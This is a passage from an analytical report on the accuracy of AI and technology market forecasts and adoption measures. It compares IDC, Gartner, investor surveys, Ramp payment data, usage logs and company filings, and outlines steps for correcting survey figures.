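| IDC, November 2024 | 4 years | AI servers and storage, 2028 | 0.34 so far |
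| IDC, February 2025 | 3 years | AI servers and storage, 2028 | 0.70 so far |
| Gartner, September 2025 | 3 months | Generative AI models, 2025 | 1.09 |
| US firms, early 2025 | 6 months | Share of firms using AI | About 1.0 |
| US firms, November 2025 | 6 months | Share of firms using AI | 1.08 |
| US firms, May 2026 | 6 months | Share of firms using AI | 0.92 at most |

All the short-range forecasts were within about 10% of the outcome, and most of the long-range ones were not. But the two groups also cover different quantities, and the table has no forecast of the share of firms using AI several years ahead. We therefore can't tell whether the short-range forecasts were more accurate because adoption is easier to predict than spending or because six months is easier to predict than four years.

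The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. IDC's two errors come from the same data-centre boom, which also explains most of Gartner's revisions for 2026. A forecaster who adjusted every AI forecast upwards on this evidence would be relying on one event, and if construction slowed, the next few forecasts could all be too high.

### Predictions about AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gartner has predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Checking this would require counting the projects and deciding what counts as a cancellation, such as whether replacing one agent with another does. S&P Global's finding that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects makes the prediction believable, but that survey counted companies, not projects, and covered all kinds of AI.

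A high cancellation rate would be compatible with rapid growth, because companies could abandon nearly half of their projects and still spend twice as much on the rest. In November, Gartner forecast that spending on AI agents and assistants would more than double, from $30 billion in 2026 to $67 billion in 2027. Once Gartner reports the actual figure for 2027, a forecaster interested in deployment would learn more from it than from the share of projects that failed.

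IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) predicted that agents would help raise AI spending to $1.3 trillion in 2029, more than 26% of all IT spending. This total includes much more than agents, so the forecast could prove correct even if few companies used them.

Such predictions can be hard to check. In 2017 Datamation reported Gartner's prediction that practically all new software would contain some form of AI by 2020, but nobody appears to have counted how much of it did. Gartner's own figures imply that AI software made up only about 22% of software spending in 2025. That makes the prediction look very premature, but customers spend a lot on old products, and the prediction covered only new ones.

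## Do the errors run in one direction, and do financial interests explain them?

Analysts mostly overestimated the number of connected devices and underestimated spending on cloud computing and AI data centres. Halving every forecast would have improved many of the device forecasts but made every cloud forecast worse. Any explanation based on the publishers' financial interests has to account for errors in both directions.

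### Bias and noise

Bias is the tendency of forecasts to miss on the same side, and noise is their scatter. Both are easiest to measure with logarithms:

- error = log(forecast ÷ outcome)
- bias = average error
- noise = standard deviation of the errors
- average squared error = bias² + noise²

On a logarithmic scale, a forecast that is twice the outcome and one that is half of it are equally large errors in opposite directions. Their ratios to the outcome average 1.25, which looks like a bias, but the logarithms of those ratios average zero.

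A correction factor can remove only bias, the error that forecasts share. If every forecast were twice the outcome, dividing by two would make them all exact. If half the forecasts were twice the outcome and the rest were half of it, dividing by two would correct the high ones but reduce the low ones to a quarter of the outcome.

Telling bias from noise takes many independent outcomes. If forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, an average overestimate of 25% exceeds the usual margin of error only in a sample of about 37 or more. Analysts who cover the same technology tend to err in the same direction. All 12 device forecasts compared earlier were too high, and all four cloud forecasts were too low. These 16 forecasts are therefore closer to two independent cases, which is far too few to show whether technology forecasts in general tend to be too high or too low.

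### Studies of many forecasts

Researchers have scored several larger collections of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a forecast's method, time horizon and seven other attributes affected its accuracy. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

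Mullins (2018), who had also worked on the earlier study, applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. These forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including an adventure novel. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967.

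| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | The event happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 were on technology | The event happened near the predicted date | 37% for technology, 18% for the economy |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | The technology was available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |
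| Albright | 100, on technology | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |

The hit rates depend heavily on the scoring rule. If a technology was forecast for 2020 but was available by 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while under the 30% rule it would usually be a failure because the technology arrived too early. Their list also contains nearly opposite forecasts. One was that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that no ground or air platform would have them, so one of the two was very likely to be right.

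The choice of documents also matters. Fye et al. and Mullins used the same rule, but the success rate for long-range technology forecasts was 14% in one study and 37% in the other.

Both studies that measured dates found that events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. This is the best evidence against a general bias towards optimism, but it leaves out events that never happened, because they have no date. For example, if 30 of 100 predicted events happen on time, 20 early, 20 late and 30 never, the dates look balanced even though 50 of the forecasts were too optimistic and only 20 too cautious.

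None of these studies scored forecasts of market size. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. A robot scout that was built and tested would count as a success even if no army bought it in quantity. They recommend this measure because adoption also depends on market and competitive conditions, but a forecaster of AI deployment needs to predict those conditions.

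Forecasts about information technology did better than others in three of the four studies. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average score was 87% for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. AI market forecasts should not be expected to have the same advantage. Connected devices and cloud computing are also information technology, and forecasters who correctly expected both to spread were still wrong about their size by a factor of nearly two or more.

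There is a little evidence on forecasts of adoption itself. Kott and Perconti describe TechCast, a project that predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported that its forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. But experts apparently judged whether each technology had reached 30%, and the disagreement between surveys of AI use shows how uncertain that judgement can be.

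Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate in Mullins's study, but this may not mean that quantities involving money are harder to predict than inventions. About half of the economic forecasts came from imagining scenarios, which did worse than analysing numerical trends. Fye and colleagues similarly found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that numerical trends and shorter horizons also gave better results in an extension of their study to 1,055 forecasts.

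Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded Mullins's study, was not persuaded that much could be learned from this evidence. Its essay *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that forecasters can score well by predicting only easy things. Mullins and Fye and colleagues both compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy found those comparisons unconvincing. A better test would compare each forecast with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend.

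### The hype cycle

If expectations for a technology swing from too high to too low, the direction of a forecast's error depends on when it was made. Gartner's "hype cycle", which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995, describes such a swing. Publicity about a breakthrough raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". When early projects disappoint, expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover as companies learn what the technology is good for, and it then enters mainstream use. Gartner publishes a chart every year that places current technologies on this curve.

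Gartner's hype cycle does not seem reliable enough for forecasters to use it to mark figures down near the peak and up in the trough. Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, checked 20 years of the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), and the firm said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". Few technologies had passed through the whole cycle, and Gartner had missed most of the important ones until they were well on their way to wide use. The 1995 chart included speech recognition, which seemed nearly finished but took decades longer to mature, and "emergent computing", which disappeared from view.

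Some of the placements were accurate, though. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) reprinted an extract in which Mullany notes that people in 2000 already thought quantum computing was more than a decade away. In 2016, he thought it probably still was.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten don't recover. A forecaster who predicted a recovery for every technology in the trough would therefore be wrong more often than right. Cloud computing skipped the cycle and grew in almost a straight line.

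Academic researchers have also questioned the model. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) treated the curve's forecasting power as a claim that needs evidence, since companies may plan their marketing around it.

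The tests by Mullany and The Economist both relied on Gartner's charts, and a technology can disappear from a chart because it failed or because Gartner's analysts found something newer to write about. Ethan Mollick, an academic whom The Economist consulted, called the underlying information "vibe-based data". The tests are good evidence that the charts forecast poorly, but weaker evidence about how often public enthusiasm rises, collapses and returns.

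Expectations can also fall without use falling. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment". The Economist's article reported that US firms' use of AI, as measured by the BTOS's old, narrow question, had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1% in 2024. The rate on that question roughly doubled by the autumn of 2025.

### The metaverse

Gartner and McKinsey made predictions about the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds in which people would work, shop and socialise, near the peak of enthusiasm for the idea. In February 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse and 30% of organisations would have products and services ready for it. Later that year, McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030.

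Gartner's prediction about people's time has almost certainly failed. Nobody counts hours spent in the metaverse, but the prediction required a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people. Gartner's definition did not require a headset, so some online games could arguably count. Even the most popular of those have far fewer than two billion daily players. The prediction about organisations is too vague to check, because a shop could call its existing website "ready".

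McKinsey's figure describes potential value, so it will be hard to check even after 2030.

### Which forecasts people remember

The metaverse and the forecast of 50 billion connected devices are now standard examples of hype. Forrester's forecast for cloud computing was too low by a similar proportion, but it makes a less interesting story. Open Philanthropy observes that people choose examples to suit their view of long-range forecasting, with believers listing predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing embarrassing failures.

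Almost every list of forecasts leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation of their study than the vagueness of the forecasts. Counting these omissions as errors would add only underestimates to the record, because an analyst who published no estimate in 2018 for chatbots that write essays and computer code had, in effect, forecast zero sales.

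Repetition favours bold forecasts. Suppose that several analysts forecast a market independently, that none of them is biased, and that each is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The highest forecast will still usually be too high, and more so as the number of analysts grows:

| Number of forecasts | Highest forecast ÷ outcome, typically |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
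| 30 | 2.3 |

The lowest of ten forecasts would be about half the actual outcome, but a journalist or a start-up seeking money has little reason to quote it. The forecasts people hear can therefore be biased even if the analysts are not. In practice, analysts borrow from each other, which narrows the range of forecasts and reduces this effect.

Selection probably explains why Cisco's forecast of 50 billion devices became famous while Machina Research's forecast of 24 billion, which was close to the outcome, did not. But the less famous device forecasts were also too high, which selection can't explain. This suggests that the analysts made the same mistake.

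### Who pays research firms

Gartner had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025 from research, conferences and consulting. Its clients include technology suppliers, the companies and government agencies that buy from them, and investment firms. Suppliers tend to like large forecasts, which help them raise money and persuade customers. Buyers would rather have accurate forecasts, because one that is too high may lead them to spend money on something that fails.

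A single publication can serve several of these groups. WHYY's *Believe the hype* put the price of the full hype cycle report at $7,500 and described most buyers as entrepreneurs and large companies. Some use the charts to decide what to buy, and others to decide what to sell.

Commissioned research creates a more direct conflict of interest. A supplier pays a research firm for a study and then publishes it under the firm's name. Forrester, for example, sells studies of a product's "total economic impact", and the supplier usually names the customers that Forrester interviews. Few suppliers would nominate a dissatisfied customer, so Forrester can calculate the interviewed customers' savings correctly and still produce a figure that is too high for the average customer. Suppliers can also choose not to publish a study if they dislike the result.

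A commissioned figure can be pessimistic about AI. A high failure rate, like the one from IDC's research with Lenovo, can help sell advice or better tools.

NetScout, which sells network-monitoring systems, sued Gartner in 2014 over its position in a "Magic Quadrant", a chart that rates suppliers on their vision and their ability to execute it. NetScout alleged that Gartner favoured suppliers that bought its services. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because it considered the ratings to be opinions, which defamation law protects. The ruling didn't establish whether payments affect ratings. The case also concerned a company's ranking against its rivals, and a supplier has much more to gain from a better ranking than from a larger forecast for the whole market.

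If commercial interests caused most forecasting errors, forecasts from organisations with nothing to sell should be more accurate. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in government documents had about the same success rate as those from other sources. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because governments have interests too, and as New Space Economy notes, an agency may call a technology promising in order to protect its budget. Mullins's study adds little evidence, because 10 of its 16 documents came from governments or bodies such as the United Nations, and none came from a firm like Gartner or IDC.

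### Two investors' surveys of AI buyers

Surveys of AI buyers provide a more direct test because two investors in rival AI companies have published them. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) calls their surveys the two most-cited surveys of the market and compares the results.

| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
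|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Respondents | About 500 decision-makers at US companies | 100 executives at the world's 2,000 largest listed companies |
| Measure | Share of companies' spending on language models | Share of companies with the lab's models in production |
| Anthropic | 40% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 78% |

Each survey puts its publisher's investment ahead. Costa attributes part of the disagreement to the surveys' different measures, but adds that the rest favors each firm's holdings.

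The difference in measures could explain the whole disagreement. Most large companies use several labs, so one lab can have more customers while another earns more from each. For both surveys to be right, the average Anthropic customer would have to spend more than the average OpenAI customer by a factor of:

- (40 ÷ 44) ÷ (27 ÷ 78) ≈ 2.6

This is plausible, because software developers use AI heavily and Anthropic is strong in that market. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic receives 54% of spending on AI for coding. But that estimate also comes from an Anthropic investor, so it can't confirm the explanation on its own.

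Independent data support Andreessen Horowitz's adoption figures. Costa cites a panel of roughly 1,000 companies in which about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. At those rates, Menlo Ventures' spending shares would be correct only if Anthropic's average customer spent about 2.3 times as much as OpenAI's. Costa cites no comparable independent data on how spending is divided.

The pattern that Costa describes is also weak evidence of bias. With only two labs and two investors, any disagreement over which lab leads would match the investors' holdings half the time by chance. Menlo Ventures may also have invested in Anthropic because it had seen customers spending heavily on Anthropic's models, rather than reporting heavy spending because it had invested. Neither firm published only results that favored its investments. Andreessen Horowitz reported that Anthropic had gained more ground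 than any other lab. The two surveys also agreed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% or 89% of spending, and neither investor had an obvious reason to misstate that total.

A stronger test would be to ask the same companies the same questions about both adoption and spending. If the investors' surveys still disagreed, their choice of measure could no longer explain the disagreement.

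Costa also has financial interests. He works for AIx4All and for HCLTech, an IT services company. His paper argues that companies need a common system for managing models from several labs, which is the kind of project an IT services company could sell. He isn't neutral, but that is no reason to reject his comparison, since readers can check the arithmetic.

### Interests and the cloud forecasts

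Forrester sold research to technology suppliers when it forecast the cloud market at about 60% of its eventual size. Gartner's later forecast was also too low, and so were IDC's first forecasts for AI data centres. A financial interest in high forecasts can't be the main cause of these errors.

Some of the research firms' clients may have wanted low forecasts. In 2011 many clients sold ordinary servers and software licences, and cloud growth threatened their sales. But if financial interests can explain high and low forecasts equally well, they don't help anyone predict which way the next forecast will be wrong.

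It is also possible that Forrester's analysts exaggerated and still forecast too low a figure. If commercial pressure had added 20% to their forecast, their estimate without it would have been only about half the outcome. The cloud case therefore doesn't rule out that financial interests inflated the forecast, but it shows that any such inflation can be smaller than the error from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a new market.

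Publishers with similar interests can also get very different results because they use different methods, as with the three US surveys of AI use and with Deloitte's and Gartner's surveys of blockchain.

Financial interests probably have the most influence over what a publisher chooses to measure and which result it puts in the headline. They also have more influence over figures that nobody can check. IDC's forecasts of server spending can be checked against suppliers' sales figures within months, and the firm has had to revise them in public. Gartner's estimate of $3.1 trillion of business value from blockchain can't be checked that way, so a publisher risks very little by exaggerating an estimate of that kind.

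## What do spending records, usage logs and company filings add?

Payments, software logs and annual reports provide evidence of AI use without relying on survey answers, so they avoid errors caused by vague questions and ill-informed respondents. But each covers only one company's customers or one kind of firm, and each records something slightly different from use. A payment, for example, shows that a firm bought AI, but not whether anyone used it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, notes that researchers often treat "adopting", "using" and "investing in" AI as the same thing, and rarely state which of them their data record.

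### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp examines card, invoice and bank payments by more than 85,000 US businesses that use its software. It identifies AI purchases from merchants' names and the items listed on receipts, and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. The share of adopters rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports 56.8% for October.

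The index leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed, which began republishing Ramp's data in October 2026, says the index also leaves out AI features built into other software. For instance, only 4.3% of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but many more probably had Google's Gemini model through their ordinary office subscriptions.

Payment records are much better than surveys at showing how unevenly firms spend. In September 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,568, about 600 times as much. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

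Spending understates growth in use when prices are falling. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Between late September and late October 2026, businesses in Ramp's token data used 37% more tokens but spent only 9% more, because the average price fell by about a fifth. Token counts are an imperfect measure of work, since an AI agent may use far more tokens than a chatbot to do the same job.

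The token data come from a smaller group of customers, which Ramp says is not representative. Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51% to 61% between those two weeks. But Kharazian reports that over October as a whole, spending grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). A few large customers can probably move a weekly share by 10 percentage points.

Even so, these data allow a rough test of whether the two investors' surveys of AI buyers can both be right. Dividing each lab's share of token spending by its share of Ramp's customers suggests that the average Anthropic customer spent 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as the average OpenAI customer. That ratio would have to be at least 2.3 for the surveys to be consistent. The test is rough because it leaves out subscriptions and uses data from most of a year after the surveys.

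Ramp has also changed its method. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a new method, which put Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points in a month, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. If those figures are for May, the new method implies 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI in April. That would put OpenAI ahead in the month when the old method showed Anthropic ahead.

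### Did the Census Bureau undercount AI use?

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old BTOS question about "producing goods or services" was confusing and missed work such as finance and sales. It quotes a Census Bureau document explaining why the bureau changed the wording. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, but further discussion showed that they used AI for tasks such as hiring, accounting or project management.

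Ramp's data also help confirm that the new wording caused the jump in the BTOS rate from about 10% to 17% in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put adoption at 45% that month, unchanged from October, so firms don't seem to have suddenly started buying AI.

Ramp was right about the question's wording, but its figure is still a poor estimate for the whole country. The new wording closed only about seven points of a 35-point gap. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its 50.4% for March with the government's 18.9%, and in September the gap was about 32 points. Some of the difference arises because Ramp counts payments over a month and the BTOS counts use over two weeks, but the BTOS also includes free tools, which should narrow the gap.

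Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that becomes a Ramp customer. Ramp describes its customers as larger, faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than typical US firms, although software start-ups make up less than 10% of them. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that such firms may be more likely to adopt AI. Goldschlag argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that Ramp's data can't be informative about national trends without proper reweighting.

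Ramp publishes results by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights, but reweighting won't bring them down to the BTOS rate of about 24%. Half of the small businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September 2026. Of the seven sectors it lists, accommodation and food had the lowest rate, at 33%, so no weighting of those sectors can produce a lower average. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to differences between firms that choose Ramp and firms of the same size and sector that don't.

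Ramp prefers to treat its customers as a preview of what other businesses will do. That would make the index useful for forecasting, but Ramp hasn't shown how far behind other firms are or whether they will catch up.

A bank's payment records give a much lower figure. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) searched the Chase accounts of 4.6 million small firms for payments to more than 500 AI tools. By December 2025, 26.1% of the firms with employees had ever paid for AI, while 46.6% of Ramp's customers paid in that month alone. The Chase figure may be too low, because owners can pay for subscriptions from accounts at other banks. It is still much easier to reconcile with the BTOS rate of 18% than Ramp's figure is.

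Chase's records also show that median spending can fall even when interest in AI isn't declining. Median monthly spending among firms that paid for AI fell from about $80 in 2022 to $30 in 2025 because many new users joined on cheap subscriptions. Firms that first paid in 2019 had raised their spending from about $50 a month to $90.

### Usage logs

AI companies can see how people use their products in far more detail than surveys can show, and they use AI to sort the conversations. Anthropic (2026) has its Claude model answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work and whether Claude succeeded. Its index also matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each US occupation.

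In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that 17% of Claude conversations produced an explanation and 15% a document or report. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The logs also show how much work people delegate. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one human instruction in Claude Code, its coding tool.

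OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies. Goldschlag reports that writing was the most common task in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Microsoft's researchers used about 200,000 conversations with the Copilot assistant to score how applicable AI is to each occupation. They found AI most useful for creating, processing and communicating information.

Logs can test claims that would be hard to test with a survey, such as many investors' assumption that AI agents do a growing share of work around the clock without human direction. If they did, use should be spreading into the weekend. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use followed the same weekly pattern as their card spending, which suggests that people still start most of the work. This doesn't show how much agents do alone, because the pattern would be the same if an engineer started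 an agent on Tuesday morning and left it running until evening.

Some logs record accounts instead of conversations. Okta, which sells login software to companies, charts the number of business accounts for leading AI applications, but it scales the counts so that the highest monthly figure is 100. Readers can see which applications are growing but not how many companies use them.

### Platform selection

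The users of one AI product are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, call the resulting error platform selection. They measure how well a platform represents each occupation:

- representation = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of the country's jobs

Computing occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude but only 3.4% of US jobs, a ratio of about 9.4. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, a ratio of 0.08. Using conversations to measure an occupation's exposure to AI therefore confuses how useful AI is for the work with how many people in that occupation use Claude. More conversations from the same platform won't fix this, because they come from the same kinds of people.

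Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure measure matters, using 13.1 million survey records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, and repeated the calculation with ten measures of exposure based on Claude and Copilot. The estimated fall in employment varied by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the first release of the Claude data and 0.22 with the latest. Estimates using data from Claude's business channel showed a rise in employment instead, but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

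Replacing each platform's mix of occupations with that of the US workforce shrank the estimated effect by 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. For a widely cited measure based partly on Claude's logs, the effect shrank by 93% and could no longer be distinguished from zero.

This correction can't remove differences within an occupation, such as those between accountants who use Claude and accountants who don't. It also moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the list of exposed occupations. Those are very large occupations, so the corrected measure may partly reflect how many people do a job.

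Usage logs also identify tasks more reliably than people's jobs. Yin and Ogut cite research by Bick and colleagues on OpenAI's data, in which more than 15% of chats fell under "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email isn't necessarily an editor. Anthropic's survey of Claude users found a similar mismatch for managers, who made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing, close to that field's share of usage, so programmers do appear to be overrepresented among Claude users.

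Investors already use these logs to draw conclusions about the whole economy. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's index to estimate that real wage growth had declined by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations and by 24.3% among service workers. Another company's logs might produce different estimates, especially for service workers, since some of their occupations barely appear in Claude's data.

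### Annual reports

US law prohibits listed companies from making materially false or misleading statements in their annual reports. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the paragraphs about AI from the reports of 510 large companies between 2016 and 2025. They had an AI model score each company for each year from 1 (no evidence that it uses AI) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and finances), and checked the results by hand.

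In 2025, 11% of the S&P 500 companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which requires both AI in production and an explicit expectation of financial benefits. The total of 21% is well below the March 2026 BTOS rate of 35% for firms with at least 250 employees, even though S&P 500 companies are among the largest in the country.

The strict scoring explains much of this. The payments company Fiserv reported using AI for customer service, data analysis and fraud prevention, but scored 3 because it didn't emphasise the financial results. It could easily have answered yes to the BTOS question about using AI. 18% of companies scored 1, so the share "using AI" ranges from 21% to 82%, depending on whether trials and early exploration count.

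Annual reports contain only what companies choose or are required to tell investors. A retailer might not mention that its office staff use chatbots, while a company that wants to seem modern can emphasize AI without saying anything false.

Yu and colleagues compared their average scores for each industry with two other sources. The correlation was 0.76 with the BTOS for 2023–24 and 0.87 with Ramp for 2025. Three very different methods therefore identify broadly the same industries as the heaviest users of AI. These correlations may rest on few industries, though. If the comparison with Ramp used only the seven sectors in Ramp's current table, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.98.

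A high correlation doesn't show that any of the sources has the right level. Suppose one survey puts AI use in three industries at 10%, 20% and 30%, and another puts it at 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the second survey's figures are at least 30 points higher throughout. In general, the correlation is 1 whenever:

- figure in one source = *a* + *b* × figure in the other

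for any *a* and any positive *b*. The first survey could be right, or the second, or neither.

Two sources can also rise and fall together at very different levels. Comparing industries doesn't test whether they do, so that requires a separate comparison over time. Between November 2025 and October 2026, Ramp's rate rose from 45% to 57% and the BTOS rate from 17% to about 25%. Both show that AI use grew, but the proportional increase was about 26% in Ramp's data and more than 40% in the BTOS.

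### Gross and net revenue

AI companies' revenue also records what customers paid, but not all of them calculate it the same way. News stories usually give annualised revenue, which is typically the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the true figure was about $20 billion lower, because the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

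Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company keeps $40. OpenAI's gross revenue from the sale is $100 and its net revenue is $60. Accounting rules can require OpenAI to report either figure, depending on which company controls the service before the customer receives it.

Most of the difference between the $70 billion and the later $50 billion came from the method of counting, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had lost 29% of its sales. Comparing OpenAI's net revenue with Anthropic's gross revenue would also make OpenAI look too small. The earlier $44 billion total for the two companies may have mixed the two methods in this way.

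A forecaster therefore needs to put the labs' figures on a common basis before comparing or adding them. Net revenue is better for estimating what the labs earn, and gross revenue is closer to what customers spend on the labs' models. Adding the labs' gross revenue to the cloud companies' sales would count some payments twice.

### The sources compared

Goldschlag warns that a private company can stop publishing its data whenever publication is no longer profitable. Companies may also publish irregularly. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed its last update as 26 June. In the table, delay means the time from the end of the period covered to publication.

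| Source | What it measures | Delay | Coverage | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that report using AI in the past two weeks | Under a month | US firms with employees | Sells no AI |
| McKinsey's 2026 survey | Respondents who report that their organisation regularly uses AI | About 11 weeks | 1,719 volunteers, many at large firms | Sells advice on AI |
| Ramp | Firms that paid for AI in a month, and how much | Under two weeks | More than 85,000 of its customers | Sells expense software, including a tool for managing AI spending; says it doesn't sell the data |
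| JPMorganChase | Firms that have ever paid for AI, and how much they pay | About 3.5 months | 4.6 million small firms with Chase accounts | Sells banking to small firms |
| Anthropic's index | Tasks in Claude conversations | About eight weeks for the January 2026 report | Claude users, with many programmers | Sells Claude |
| OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies | Tasks in ChatGPT and Copilot conversations | Under a year | Users of each product | Sell those products |
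| Yu and colleagues | How central AI is in companies' annual reports | About 11 months | S&P 500 companies | University researchers, but the companies write the reports |
| AI labs' reported revenue | Customers' payments, gross or net | Often a few weeks or less | Each lab's paying customers | Labs want to attract investors |

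## How can a forecaster correct a survey figure or a growth projection?

Publishers seldom measure exactly what a forecaster needs, but a forecaster can often work out a usable estimate from what they do publish. There are seven steps:

1. State the exact quantity.
2. Convert each source's figure to that definition.
3. Correct the sample, where the data allow it.
4. Use a source's changes over time before its level.
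5. Count reports that copy one another once.
6. Combine the estimates that remain.
7. Widen the range.

Combining figures is a late step in the correction, because an average of Ramp's payment rate, a survey of executives and a survey of workers isn't an estimate of anything.

### Defining the quantity and correcting the sample

"How many US firms will use AI by the end of 2027?" is too vague to forecast, because official and executive surveys from the same month gave very different answers. A forecaster could instead ask, "What percentage of US firms with employees will report using AI in any business function, in the BTOS survey for the two weeks to 26 December 2027, as first published?" This wording specifies how to weight firms, which uses count, and what to do if the Census Bureau later revises the figure.

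Forecasts of money also depend on what they count. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 339 experts gave a median forecast of $260 billion for global private investment in AI in 2030. Gartner puts AI spending in 2026 at about ten times that. The figures are compatible because the experts were forecasting a series that covers only certain investments in private companies and probably leaves out the data centres that listed companies build.

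The safest way to convert a figure from one definition to another is to use a source that has measured both. Census Bureau economists, for example, calculated the BTOS rate with both firm weights and employment weights. A conversion based on other data is riskier. The St. Louis Fed's projection from European data was twice the rate from the new BTOS question, so a forecaster who uses such a conversion should allow for a twofold error.

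If a survey publishes results by firm size, a forecaster can reweight them to match the real mix of firms. If it discloses how many people failed a screening question, the forecaster can multiply the result by the share who passed, which removes most of the screening's effect. Many industry surveys publish neither. The level of a figure from such a survey is almost no evidence about the whole economy, but changes in the figure may still be useful.

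### The house-effect model

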